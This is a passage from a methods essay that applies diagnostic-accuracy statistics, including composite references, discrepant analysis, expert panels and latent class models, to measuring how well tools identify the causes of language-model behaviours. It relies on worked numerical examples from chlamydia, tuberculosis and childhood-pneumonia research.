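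Rules can also give some components more weight. In a study of whether patients were taking their tuberculosis medicine, a positive urine test counted for two points, and three weaker signs, such as the patient's own report, counted for one each. Patients needed three points to qualify. Auditors who trusted prompt edits most could give the prompt edit two points and the other checks one each, and also require three points. A candidate would then need support from the prompt edit and at least one other check. With the assumed error rates, this rule has a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 99.5%.

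### When another test makes the composite worse

Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, proved that adding components under the "any positive" rule does not always give a better reference. Each added component raises the composite's sensitivity but, unless that component never gives a false alarm, lowers its specificity. The composite can therefore be a worse reference than one of its components alone.

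The auditing tool from the previous section has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. At 10% prevalence, its apparent sensitivity is 52.6% against one check. Under the "any positive" rule, this falls to 45.6% with two checks, 40.2% with three, and 33.0% with five, even though the tool is unchanged, because each added check brings more false alarms into the composite.

As with a single reference, the scores also depend on prevalence:

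| Reference | Apparent sensitivity, 10% prevalence | Apparent specificity, 10% prevalence | Apparent sensitivity, 50% prevalence | Apparent specificity, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 52.6% | 87.6% | 75.3% | 73.2% |
| Any positive | 40.2% | 89.8% | 71.1% | 87.9% |
| All positive | 79.8% | 85.2% | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| Majority | 74.6% | 88.3% | 79.4% | 77.5% |

Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that scores based on composites may not be comparable across studies. Using the same checks and the same rule would not solve this problem.

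Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the size of these errors as formulas. If the errors are conditionally independent, the apparent sensitivity is too low by

(1 − π)(1 − SpR)(Se + Sp − 1) / P(R+)

When the composite is the reference, only its false alarms distort the estimate of the tool's sensitivity, and only its misses distort the estimate of its specificity. This suggests using two rules on the same data, "all positive" to estimate sensitivity and "any positive" to estimate specificity. At 10% prevalence, that gives 79.8% and 89.8%, almost exactly the true values. However, the method depends heavily on the checks being independent. If all three tend to confirm only the most obvious causes, "all positive" will test the tool on easy cases.

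Dendukuri and colleagues attribute the problem to the composite's yes-or-no result, which hides how certain each case is. In the example at 10% prevalence, a candidate confirmed by all three checks has a 99.7% chance of being a real cause, while one confirmed by only one has a 13% chance. The "any positive" rule labels both as real causes. Dendukuri and colleagues instead recommend latent class analysis, the subject of the next section, which estimates a probability for each case.

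A composite can also be less sensitive than the test it is used to evaluate. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The usual composite combines cultures of blood, sputum and other samples from the airways. A review of 27 studies using a latent class model suggested that a quick urine test was more sensitive than this composite.

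### The case for a fixed rule

Naaktgeboren and colleagues, two of whom (van Smeden and Reitsma) later helped write the 2015 critique, made the case for composites before these critiques appeared. They already accepted that a composite cannot fully remove the bias and that tests added after the first few contribute mostly false positives. They defended composites as transparent, because anyone can see which results led to a diagnosis, apply the same rule to other patients and object if it seems wrong. Where doctors cannot define the disease precisely, the rule also states the working definition they are using.

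For audits, this is the strongest reason to use a composite, because people can describe a cause at several levels. Under an "any positive" rule, something counts as a cause if it shows up on at least one level. Under an "all positive" rule, the word "refund" must trigger the behavior, the training data must contain the association, and the developers must recognize it. These are different target conditions, and a tool could do well on one and badly on the other. A written rule makes clear which one the researchers chose.

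Dendukuri and colleagues reply that clinicians need yes-or-no rules because they must decide whether to treat a patient, but researchers measuring a test's accuracy don't have to make that decision. That is a good argument against treating the composite as the truth. But researchers still have to say what the tests are meant to detect, since a statistical model can also estimate the wrong thing.

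Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend that researchers fix the rule for combining results before the study and report the index test's results separately for each combination of component results. Three yes-or-no checks have eight possible combinations, so an audit team could publish an eight-row table from which readers could calculate the score under a different rule. Naaktgeboren and colleagues also advise choosing components that examine different aspects of the disease, because tests that miss the same patients add nothing to one another. Prompt edits and training-data searches probably meet this condition better than two versions of a prompt edit.

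Missing results are harder to handle. If a developer does not release its training data, nobody outside the company can do the search. Under the "any positive" rule, the investigators can still confirm a candidate that the prompt edit supports. If both remaining checks are negative, the composite cannot classify the candidate, and dropping all such cases could bias the score.

### Discrepant analysis and the chlamydia dispute

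In the 1990s researchers were evaluating new tests for the sexually transmitted bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* that copy its DNA until there is enough to detect. The established reference was culture, which misses infections, so when a new test was positive and culture was negative, it was reasonable to suspect that culture was wrong. In a method called *discrepant analysis*, researchers therefore ran a further test, the resolver, only on specimens where the two disagreed, and took its result as the truth.

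Retesting only the disagreements can never lower the new test's score, because each disputed specimen either remains a disagreement or becomes an agreement, and the specimens that already agree are not retested.

Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, argued that the resulting estimates are too high even if the resolver is perfect. A small example shows why. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are infected. The new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Culture has a sensitivity of 70% and never gives a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the expected results are:

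| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 56 infected | 24 infected, 45 healthy |
| New test negative | 14 infected | 6 infected, 855 healthy |

Measured against culture alone, the new test's sensitivity is 56/70, or 80%, which is correct. Its specificity is 861/930, or 92.6%, which is slightly too low. The researchers then send the 83 disputed specimens to a perfect resolver, which confirms the 24 infections that culture missed and the 14 that the new test missed, and shows that the other 45 patients are healthy. The researchers now count 94 infections, of which the new test found 80, so they estimate its sensitivity at 85.1%. That estimate is too high, even though the resolver is perfect, because nobody retested the six infected patients whom both tests missed.

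The specificity, however, rises to 861/906, or 95.0%, almost exactly the true value. Supporters of discrepant analysis argued that its specificity estimates were usually less biased than those based on culture and that the remaining bias was small. Hadgu's later article, *Discrepant analysis*, disputed both claims and called the method unscientific. The example supports the defenders on specificity, but it assumes a perfect resolver. If the resolver is another DNA test that makes the same mistakes as the new one, it will agree with the new test in every disputed case, and the new test's estimated sensitivity and specificity will both be 100%.

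Subtil and colleagues note that discrepant analysis has had far more critics than defenders, but they also find that it gives the best estimates in some situations. The auditing example is one of them. Suppose the investigators compare the tool with the prompt edit and use the training-data search as the resolver. At 10% prevalence, discrepant analysis gives an estimated sensitivity of 87.3% for the tool, which is much closer to the true value of 80% than the 52.6% obtained with the prompt edit alone.

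This procedure inflates the measured sensitivity of bad tools more than that of good ones. It gives 67.2% to a tool whose true sensitivity is 50%, and 27.9% to a tool that reports one pair in ten at random and so has a true sensitivity of 10%. Researchers who don't know a tool's accuracy can't tell whether its score is slightly too high or nearly three times the true value.

The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss how to handle discrepant results. Its later guidance gave special attention to the problems with retesting only the specimens on which a new test and the reference disagree. Subtil and colleagues report that the agency considers this practice inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Some researchers still use it. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource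 Setting* (2021), a study of a rapid chlamydia test in Fiji, the team did no further testing when the new test and the reference agreed. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023) describes 53 disagreements among 313 specimens tested for sexually transmitted infections. The researchers retested 52 of them, and the retest agreed with the new test on 34.

Auditors could easily do the same thing without noticing. A team might score a tool against prompt edits and then recheck only the pairs on which the two disagree. Another might have people review an LLM judge's decisions only when the judge has marked the tool wrong. The same problem can arise in experiments with planted causes, such as AuditBench. An agent would deserve credit there for finding a quirk that the base model already had, but if the researchers look for such quirks only among the agent's apparently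 wrong answers, they will never count the ones it missed.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list modified versions of discrepant analysis in which researchers also retest a sample of the agreements, but say it is unclear whether this removes enough of the bias. With a perfect resolver and a random sample, retesting would work on average, but the sample may have to be large. In the chlamydia example, 861 specimens were negative on both tests, and six of those came from infected patients. A random sample of 200 would contain one or two of the six, or sometimes none. Auditors who recheck agreements should also mix them with the disagreements, so that whoever rechecks them doesn't know which pairs are in dispute.

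### When the index test enters its own reference

Under discrepant analysis with one resolver, a case counts as positive if at least two of the index test, the reference and the resolver give a positive result. The index test's result therefore helps determine the classification used to judge its accuracy. Researchers call the resulting error *incorporation bias*, and it can arise whenever the index test's result influences the reference.

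Suppose the developer in the refund example reads the tool's report and repeats its conclusion. The composite then includes the tool's own result. Under "any positive", the composite confirms everything the tool reports, so the tool never appears to give a false alarm and its apparent specificity is 100%, even if it reports candidates at random. Under "all positive", the composite confirms nothing that the tool rejected, so the tool's apparent sensitivity is 100%. Under the majority rule, the tool's apparent sensitivity is 87.3%, the same as under discrepant analysis, compared with 74.6% when the developer judges independently.

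Chlamydia researchers have built references with the same flaw. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a systematic review, describes a study that compared four DNA tests and counted a patient as infected if at least two of them were positive on any type of specimen. Sometimes the index test is already part of the accepted diagnosis. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* examines protein 14-3-3, a marker that doctors use to diagnose Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The usual diagnosis in living patients relies partly on the marker, so it cannot serve as an independent check of the marker's accuracy. An autopsy could, but only a small share of patients have one.

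In an audit, the tool's output can influence the reference even if the rule never mentions the tool. A developer may have used the same tool in an earlier internal investigation. The person searching the training data may know what the tool reported and look harder for documents that support it. It is safest to complete all three checks and record the results before anyone involved sees the tool's report. Where that is impossible, the investigators can at least ask the developers what evidence their account is based on and exclude any account that relies on the tool.

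### Expert panels

Some diagnoses require more judgment than a fixed rule allows. In a *panel diagnosis*, several experts review all the evidence on each patient and decide whether the disease is present. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used this method. Thirty concerned psychiatric conditions, half of them dementia, and most of the rest concerned the heart, the lungs or a mixture of diseases and specialties. A panel's advantage is that its members can interpret each result in light of the others. For example, a mildly abnormal scan may mean something different in a patient with severe symptoms than in a patient with none.

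Among the studies that reported panel size, 46% used two experts and 29% used three. Bertens and colleagues consider these panels small for cases that are difficult by definition. Most panels decided in a joint meeting instead of combining individual votes. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it may also let one confident member persuade the others, and the review found no clear evidence about which approach is better.

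Panels are also exposed to incorporation bias. Of the 53 studies that reported what their experts could see, 21 gave them all the available data and 23 withheld the results of the index test. The panel may make more mistakes without those results, since they may contain useful information. To address this, two studies used *staged unblinding*, in which the panel made one diagnosis before seeing the index test's result and another afterward, so readers could find out how much the result had influenced the experts.

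*A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections* used a carefully designed panel to evaluate a test that distinguishes the two kinds of infection using patients' own proteins. Three physicians labeled each patient without seeing one another's labels or the new test's result, and the majority decided. They could also choose "indeterminate". Patients with both kinds of infection counted as bacterial because doctors treat mixed and bacterial infections similarly.

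Audit panels would need a rule of this kind for behaviors with several causes, such as OpenAI's goblins. For the refund example, a panel might consist of someone who runs prompt experiments, someone who knows the training data and someone who studies the model's internal activations. Each would see the results of the three checks, but not the tool's report, and vote before any discussion. They would then see the tool's report and vote again. If the panel changed its verdict on 30 of 200 pairs, the researchers would report the tool's accuracy against both sets of verdicts, with the first set giving the main result. The members could also judge some pairs a second time, without seeing their earlier votes, to measure their consistency.

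This procedure works only if researchers describe it, and medical researchers often don't. Bertens and colleagues found that 83% of the studies they reviewed left out information needed to repeat the panel's work. Only 36% said how the panel handled disagreements, and reporting did not improve over time. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 items that such studies should report, including whether the experts had access to the index test and whether they had conflicts of interest. The 30 studies from 2022 and 2023 that the team checked left out a third of these items on average. Most did not say how the experts were supposed to combine the evidence or how often they agreed. Conflicts of interest would matter a great deal in an AI audit, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that made it.

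Panels can also lose information when they have to give a yes or no verdict. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, used simulations to examine how this can bias the index test's score. Suppose an audit panel is justifiably 70% sure that each of 100 candidates is a real cause. If it must answer yes or no, it will call all 100 real, although about 30 are not. A perfect tool would report only the 70 or so real causes, so researchers would calculate its sensitivity as about 70% instead of 100%. Bertens and colleagues recommend that panels record how certain they are of each diagnosis, which would let researchers give doubtful cases less weight.

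## Latent class analysis, which trusts no single test

*Latent class analysis* does not use a reference standard. Researchers treat the true status of every case as unobserved, or latent, and estimate the accuracy of all the tests at once from how often their results agree. Lim's team used this method to reassess the melioidosis test, and Asselineau's team used it to estimate the number of campylobacter infections that culture misses.

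### The model

Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, write out the basic model. Every case belongs to one of two classes, diseased or not diseased. Each test has its own sensitivity and specificity, and within a class the tests' results are independent of one another. For three tests, the probability of any pattern of results is

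P(pattern) = π·a₁·a₂·a₃ + (1 − π)·b₁·b₂·b₃

Here π is again the prevalence. For a positive result on the first test, a₁ is the test's sensitivity and b₁ is one minus its specificity. For a negative result, a₁ is one minus the test's sensitivity and b₁ is its specificity. The terms for the other tests follow the same pattern.

Suppose three auditors examine the same behavior-cause pairs. Auditor A edits prompts, B searches the training data and C reads the model's activations. The cause is real in 30% of the pairs. The auditors' sensitivities are 80%, 70% and 60%, and their specificities are 90%, 90% and 80%. The chance that A and B report a cause and C does not is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 for real causes, plus 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8 for wrong ones, or 7.3% in all.

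In practice researchers can count the patterns but don't know the seven values that produced them, so they look for the values that make the observed counts most probable. The *likelihood* of a set of values is the product of the pattern probabilities over all the cases, and the values with the highest likelihood are the estimates.

### One round of the algorithm

If researchers knew which candidates were real, they could find each auditor's accuracy by counting. If they knew the accuracies, they could calculate how likely each candidate is to be real. They know neither, so they use the *expectation-maximization algorithm*, or EM, which starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations.

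Suppose the three auditors produce the counts below for 1,000 pairs. The researchers start by guessing that half the candidates are real and that every auditor has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Under this guess, the probability that a candidate is real and all three auditors report it is 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.256, and the probability that it is wrong and all three report it is 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.004. A candidate that all three report therefore has a 0.256/0.260, or 98.5%, chance of being real. The researchers calculate this chance for every pattern of reports and multiply it by the pattern's count.

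| A | B | C | Pairs | Chance of being real, first round | Expected real causes, first round | Chance of being real, final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 102 | 98.5% | 100.4 | 99% |
| + | + | − | 73 | 80% | 58.4 | 93% |
| + | − | + | 56 | 80% | 44.8 | 78% |
| + | − | − | 79 | 20% | 15.8 | 37% |
| − | + | + | 38 | 80% | 30.4 | 67% |
| − | + | − | 67 | 20% | 13.4 | 26% |
| − | − | + | 124 | 20% | 24.8 | 9% |
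| − | − | − | 461 | 1.5% | 7.1 | 2% |

The expectation step gives 295.1 expected real causes, so the new estimate of the prevalence is 29.5%. The maximization step then recalculates the accuracies, treating these expected numbers as counts. Auditor A reported the causes in the first four patterns, which contain 219.4 of the 295.1 expected real causes, so its sensitivity becomes 74.4%. The next round starts from the new values.

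| | Starting guess | After one round | After two rounds | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 30% |
| Sensitivity of A, B, C | 80%, 80%, 80% | 74.4%, 68.7%, 67.9% | 76.3%, 69.9%, 64.5% | 80%, 70%, 60% |
| Specificity of A, B, C | 80%, 80%, 80% | 87.2%, 89.0%, 83.0% | 88.0%, 89.6%, 81.6% | 90%, 90%, 80% |

No round can lower the likelihood, and researchers stop once it barely rises. The final estimates match the values that generated the counts, although the algorithm's input did not show which candidates were real.

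The model estimates each auditor's accuracy from how often the auditors agree. A reports 31% of the pairs and B reports 28%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would report the same pair 8.7% of the time. They actually do so 17.5% of the time. Under conditional independence, only a pair's true status can link two auditors' verdicts, so the excess of 8.8 points shows that both are detecting that status. The excess is 5.9 points for A and C and 5.0 for B and C. C agrees least with the others beyond chance, so the model estimates that it is the least accurate.

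A majority vote would confirm every candidate that two auditors report. The model gives a candidate a 93% chance of being real if those two are A and B, but only 67% if they are B and C.

### When the data can determine the answer

Researchers can estimate the unknown values only if the data contain at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. Two tests produce four patterns of results, but because the total is fixed, only three of the four counts are free to vary. Three counts cannot determine five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities), which is why the campylobacter table fitted both interpretations equally well. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that three tests produce eight patterns and so seven free counts, which match the seven unknowns.

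| Design | Free numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 15 | 9 |

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if researchers use both in two populations. This gives two tables with three free numbers each. If each test's accuracy is the same in both populations, the second table adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six numbers for six unknowns. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions: the prevalences differ, each test's accuracy stays the same, and the tests are conditionally independent. If the prevalences were equal, the second table would only repeat the first. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*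 gives the general rule that R tests need at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations.

Auditors could easily find two sets of candidates with different prevalences, but it is risky to assume that each auditor is equally accurate on both. Suppose real causes make up 20% of an easy set and 50% of a harder one. Auditor A's sensitivity is 80% on the easy set and 75% on the harder one, B's is 70% and 65%, and both have a specificity of 90% on both sets. With unlimited data, the Hui-Walter method estimates A's sensitivity at 73% and B's at 63%, both lower than the true values in either set. It also estimates the prevalences at 25% and 53%. These wrong estimates fit both tables of results perfectly, so researchers could not detect the error from the fit.

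Three tests in one population also give as many unknowns as free numbers, so the model can often fit the data exactly even when its assumptions are false. With a fourth test there are six more free numbers than unknowns, which lets researchers check whether the fitted model predicts the patterns they observed. A good fit still doesn't prove the assumptions. Medical researchers often do not report any check. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies, of which 61 assumed that the tests were independent within two classes. In 28 of the 64, readers had no information to verify the model's assumptions or performance.

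A unique solution requires at least as many free numbers as unknowns, but that is not always enough. The statistician Goodman described a case in 1974 in which four yes-or-no tests and three classes give 15 free numbers for 14 unknowns, yet more than one set of values fits.

### Swapped labels and prior information

Even in the example with three auditors, a second solution fits the counts equally well, because nothing in the data shows which of the model's two classes contains the real causes. Swapping the class labels changes the prevalence to 70%, the sensitivities to 10%, 10% and 20%, and the specificities to 20%, 30% and 40%. In this version, every auditor is worse than chance, and the candidates they all reject are the most likely to be real causes.

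Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that each test is better than chance, meaning its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100%. This is a weaker condition than requiring both to exceed 50%. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested a small model as a judge and found that it accepted 79% of wrong answers. It accepted right answers even more often, so its verdicts still carried some information.

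In Bayesian versions of the model, researchers add *prior information* by specifying a range of plausible values for each unknown before they see the data. A prior that favors high accuracy determines which class is which. Priors can also make up for missing tests. If researchers had only culture and the immunoassay, for instance, they could specify that culture almost never gives a false alarm and that its sensitivity is probably between 60% and 90%.

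However, the answer then depends on the range the researchers choose. A prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate. But when the data cannot determine a value, some uncertainty remains no matter how many cases the researchers collect, and a mistaken prior can keep the estimate wrong.

### More than two categories

An auditor may have to say what kind of cause is at work, as well as whether a candidate is real. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model handles any number of categories and is also fitted with EM. It gives each observer a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probability of each answer for every true category. The matrix shows patterns of error that a single accuracy figure doesn't. For example, an auditor who searches training data might correctly identify 80% of the causes in the data but also blame the data for half of the causes in the prompt.

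With three auditors and three categories, there are 27 possible patterns of answers, and their frequencies give 26 free numbers for 20 unknowns. Three auditors who answer only yes or no cannot separate three kinds of cause, because two categories are too few.

Researchers already use the Dawid-Skene model on AI output. *ExeCRE* (2026) estimates the error rates of several AI-written programs from how their outputs agree on the same inputs. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the answers of two language models that classify comments in computer code. With two classifiers, the model has more unknowns than the data has independent values, for any number of categories, so the data alone cannot determine the unknowns. The researchers started the algorithm from 400 human labels and used priors that favor accurate classifiers.

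### Estimating the shares of several causes

Finding the cause of a child's pneumonia is more like an auditor's problem. A doctor can see that the child has pneumonia, but many viruses and bacteria can cause it, and doctors rarely take a sample from the lung. The Pneumonia Etiology Research for Child Health (PERCH) study looked for the causes of severe pneumonia in seven African and Asian countries. Its researchers enrolled 4,232 children hospitalized with severe pneumonia and 5,325 children without it from the same communities, and tested them for more than 30 possible pathogens.

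Finding a germ in a sick child's nose or throat shows little by itself about what caused their pneumonia. *Aetiology of childhood pneumonia in low- and middle-income countries* reports that 84% of the sick children in the PERCH study carried both bacteria and viruses, but so did 76% of the comparison group. *Partially-Latent Class Models (pLCM) for Case-Control Studies of Childhood Pneumonia Etiology* (Wu, Deloria-Knoll and colleagues, 2014) presents a model for this situation, with one class for each pathogen and one for children without pneumonia. The model is partially latent because researchers know which class the comparison children belong to.

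The model combines three grades of evidence:

- **Gold:** a sample from the lung, which the model assumes is always right. Fewer than 1% of the sick children had one, and they were not typical of the rest.
- **Silver:** a blood culture, which the model assumes never gives a false alarm but which misses most infections.
- **Bronze:** a nose or throat swab, which can err in both directions.

For each pathogen, the share of sick children with a positive swab is

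Positive rate = share caused × sensitivity + (1 − share caused) × false-alarm rate

The comparison children provide the false-alarm rate, since anything found in them is not causing pneumonia. The equation still has two unknowns, the share of cases the pathogen causes and the test's sensitivity. In preliminary data from one PERCH site, 25.1% of sick children and 0.8% of comparison children tested positive for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). If the swab detects every RSV pneumonia, the virus causes 24.5% of cases. That share rises to 30.7% if the swab detects 80% of RSV pneumonias and to 49.4% if it detects half. This calculation applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to one pathogen at a time. The model also requires all the shares to sum to 100% and uses the full pattern of each child's results.

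Priors narrow the range further. *Bayesian Estimation of Pneumonia Etiology* (Deloria Knoll, Fu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with assumed figures for pneumococcus, a common bacterium. Blood cultures are positive in 9 of 600 children, or 1.5%. Vaccine trials suggest that blood culture detects only 5% to 20% of these infections, because vaccination prevents many more cases of pneumonia than blood cultures reveal. This puts the true share between 7.5% and 30%. Swab results, with a sensitivity between 50% and 90%, put it between 17% and 30%, which is within the blood culture range. The full model combines both kinds of evidence while allowing for chance.

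The model also estimates the probability of each cause for each child. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, pathogen A causes most pneumonia but is also present in 60% of healthy children, while B causes fewer cases and is present in only 2%. A child who tests positive for A, B and a third pathogen probably has pneumonia caused by B, because B is rarely present when it is not the cause.

The priors matter more for some pathogens than for others. At the one site, with 432 sick children and 479 comparison children, RSV's estimated share stayed near 30% whether or not the researchers used expert knowledge of the tests' sensitivities. Without that knowledge, parainfluenza virus type 1's share rose from 6.4% to 9.4%, and pneumococcus's fell substantially. Rhinovirus's estimated share was 16.7%, although it was about as common in healthy children as in sick ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that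 this figure is too high, because the model assumes independence and the two viruses' seasons may have distorted the pattern.

Deloria Knoll, Prosperi and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Introduction to the Site-specific Etiologic Results* that, across the whole study, viruses caused 61% of severe cases in children without HIV and RSV alone caused 31%.

### From pathogens to causes of behavior

The pneumonia model fits the causes of AI behavior better than a model of a yes-or-no disease does. Auditors usually know that the behavior occurs and want to know which of several possible causes produced it, and their evidence varies in quality.

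| PERCH | Audit of language models |
|---|---|
| A child with pneumonia | An unwanted behavior |
| The list of pathogens | A list of kinds of cause, such as prompt wording, flawed training data or a faulty reward signal |
| Children without pneumonia | Comparable tasks on which the model behaves normally |
| Lung sample | A record of planting, which natural causes lack |
| Blood culture | A counterfactual experiment strict enough to give almost no false alarms |
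| Nose or throat swab | A training-data search, or a report from a tool that reads activations |

The comparison tasks would be especially useful and easy for auditors to obtain. Suppose a training-data search finds suspicious documents for 40% of unwanted behaviors, but also for 25% of tasks on which the model behaves normally. The second figure makes the first much weaker evidence against the training data. If the search detects 80% of the causes that lie in the training data, that data accounts for 27% of the unwanted behaviors, and if it detects 60%, the share rises to 43%.

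The comparison is weaker in other respects. The same virus can infect any child in the study, but a specific cause, such as the misleading parameter names in the randomNum case, may apply to only one behavior. Auditors would have to group causes into broad kinds before they could estimate how common each kind is and how well each method detects it. Investigators would still have to find the particular phrase or document behind each behavior.

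PERCH also assumes that each child's pneumonia has a single cause. *The Etiology of Childhood Pneumonia in The Gambia* acknowledges that this assumption underestimates the role of individual pathogens when two act together, although exploratory analyses gave no sign of a large error. The error could be larger for language models, where causes may often combine, as they did with OpenAI's goblins. Auditors could add classes for common combinations, but each new class adds more unknowns to estimate.

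### Inference from imperfect AI labels

The most developed recent use on AI output comes from political science, where researchers have language models label thousands of texts and then use the labels in a regression. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines at least three imperfect labels for each text and needs no human labels. It relaxes the usual assumption that labelers err independently, allowing shared errors that come from recorded features of a text, such as its length or difficulty, as long as nothing unrecorded links the errors. The method estimates each labeler's error rates, which can vary from text to text, and uses them to correct the regression.

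In a simulation based on 12,973 political advertisements, 95% confidence intervals from a majority vote of three labels contained the true value only 1.8% of the time, compared with 94.8% for Egami and Shin's method. Majority voting with 15 labels reached only 53.8%. However, the simulation generated labels that met the independence assumption, so these results show how well the method works in favorable conditions.

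A test on real data was less favorable. Egami and Shin used labels from GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 to study whether Chinese officials pass on complaints that accuse local officials of wrongdoing. Across 500 resamples of 1,412 complaints, the method's intervals contained the estimate based on expert labels 86.2% of the time. Intervals from regressions that relied on one model's labels did so between 15.4% and 57.2% of the time, and those from a method that used 500 expert labels did so 98.1% of the time. Two of the three models belong to the GPT family, and Egami and Shin warn that errors are more likely to be correlated within a family. They advise choosing labelers whose errors have different sources, even if some are less accurate, and treating several models from one family as a single group.

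Sometimes researchers need only a ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines when an LLM judge can rank other models correctly without any correct labels. If the judge marks answers only as right or wrong, is better than chance, and has the same error rates for every model, the ranking is correct even when the scores are not, because the judge's score for a model rises steadily with the model's true success rate.

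With three or more grades this no longer holds. Suppose a judge gives 0 points for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a right one. It marks 20% of model X's answers wrong, 60% partly right and 20% right, and 30%, 35% and 35% of model Y's. If the judge is always correct, Y has the higher average score, 1.05 to 1.00. But the judge may be giving partial credit to half of all wrong answers. Then 40% of X's answers and 60% of Y's are really wrong, and X has the higher average, 0.80 to 0.75. Both explanations fit the judge's marks exactly, and in both the judge has the same error rates for both models. An LLM judge that gives auditing tools partial credit for half-right causes could produce the same ambiguity.

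Vossler and colleagues therefore varied their assumptions about the judge and checked whether the ranking changed. It hardly changed on three of five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, where answers are either right or wrong, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 when they allowed the judge's error rates to differ greatly between models. On the science benchmark GPQA, their 95% intervals for the models' ranks contained the true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for bootstrap intervals, which account only for chance in the choice of questions.

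### What auditing would need

No published study appears to have fitted a latent class model to auditing methods' verdicts on causes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) comes close. It used three LLM judges to decide whether an automated audit and a human expert had identified the same root cause of a defect in a benchmark. The judges gave each of 247 pairs of findings one of three labels, and any two judges agreed on 79% to 88% of the pairs. The study does not estimate the judges' accuracy.

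Auditors would need at least three methods that rest on different evidence to fit the model, and preferably a fourth to check the fit. Repeated runs of one method do not count as separate methods. Zhang and Martinez asked each of seven models to rate the same answers ten times, and on a balanced set of questions the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Different methods can also share errors, which the next section examines.

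To estimate each cause's share, auditors would also need a closed list of candidate causes. The pneumonia model divides 100% of cases among the pathogens on its list, so if the true cause is missing, its share goes to the others. Listing every imaginable candidate could also distort the estimates. Deloria Knoll and colleagues warn that many harmless organisms, each with a tiny estimated share, can together take a substantial amount from the real causes. An "other" category might help, but no method would test for it directly, so its share would depend on how many causes the researchers thought their methods had missed.

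The model's estimates are also less stable when there are few cases. If the three auditors from the earlier example had examined only 100 pairs, with the counts scaled down and rounded, the model would estimate a prevalence of 31% and a sensitivity of 60% for auditor C. If C had then rejected two of the ten candidates that all three reported, the estimated prevalence would rise to 40% and C's sensitivity would fall to 47%. Auditor A's sensitivity would fall from 78% to 71%, although none of its verdicts had changed. A count of ten typically varies by about three through chance alone. With 1,000 pairs, the same two changed verdicts would move the estimated prevalence by less than one point.

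Menten and Lesaffre stress that all the tests in a latent class model must measure the same underlying state, which can conflict with the requirement for different evidence. Prompt edits, training-data searches and activation readings are likely to make different mistakes partly because they examine different levels of explanation. If one method tests whether a phrase triggers a behavior and another tests whether training created the association, the latent class model will still estimate a prevalence and an accuracy for each method, but the latent class may be neither kind of cause. Auditors would have to define the cause precisely enough for every method to test for the same one.

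## What happens when tests make the same mistakes

Most of the methods described so far work properly only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that one test's error on a case doesn't make another test more likely to err on it. Real tests often violate this condition. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common reasons: the tests may measure the same substance in the body, or they may all become less sensitive when the disease is mild. Auditors of language models could share errors for similar reasons. They may rely on the same experiment, or some causes may be hard for any auditor to find.

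### An auditor that repeats the reference's errors

In the earlier example of 1,000 behavior-cause pairs, the auditor missed 60 of the 300 real causes and reported 70 of the 700 wrong candidates. The reference missed 45 of the real causes and confirmed 35 of the wrong candidates. Suppose the auditor is as accurate as before, but its errors now include all of the reference's errors. This could happen if both relied on the same flawed set of prompts.

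| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor positive | 275 | 35 | 310 |
| Auditor negative | 15 | 675 | 690 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

Researchers who treat the reference as the truth will now compute a sensitivity of 94.8% and a specificity of 95.1%, though the true values are still 80% and 90%. When the errors were independent, they would have computed 71.6% and 85.6% for the same auditor.

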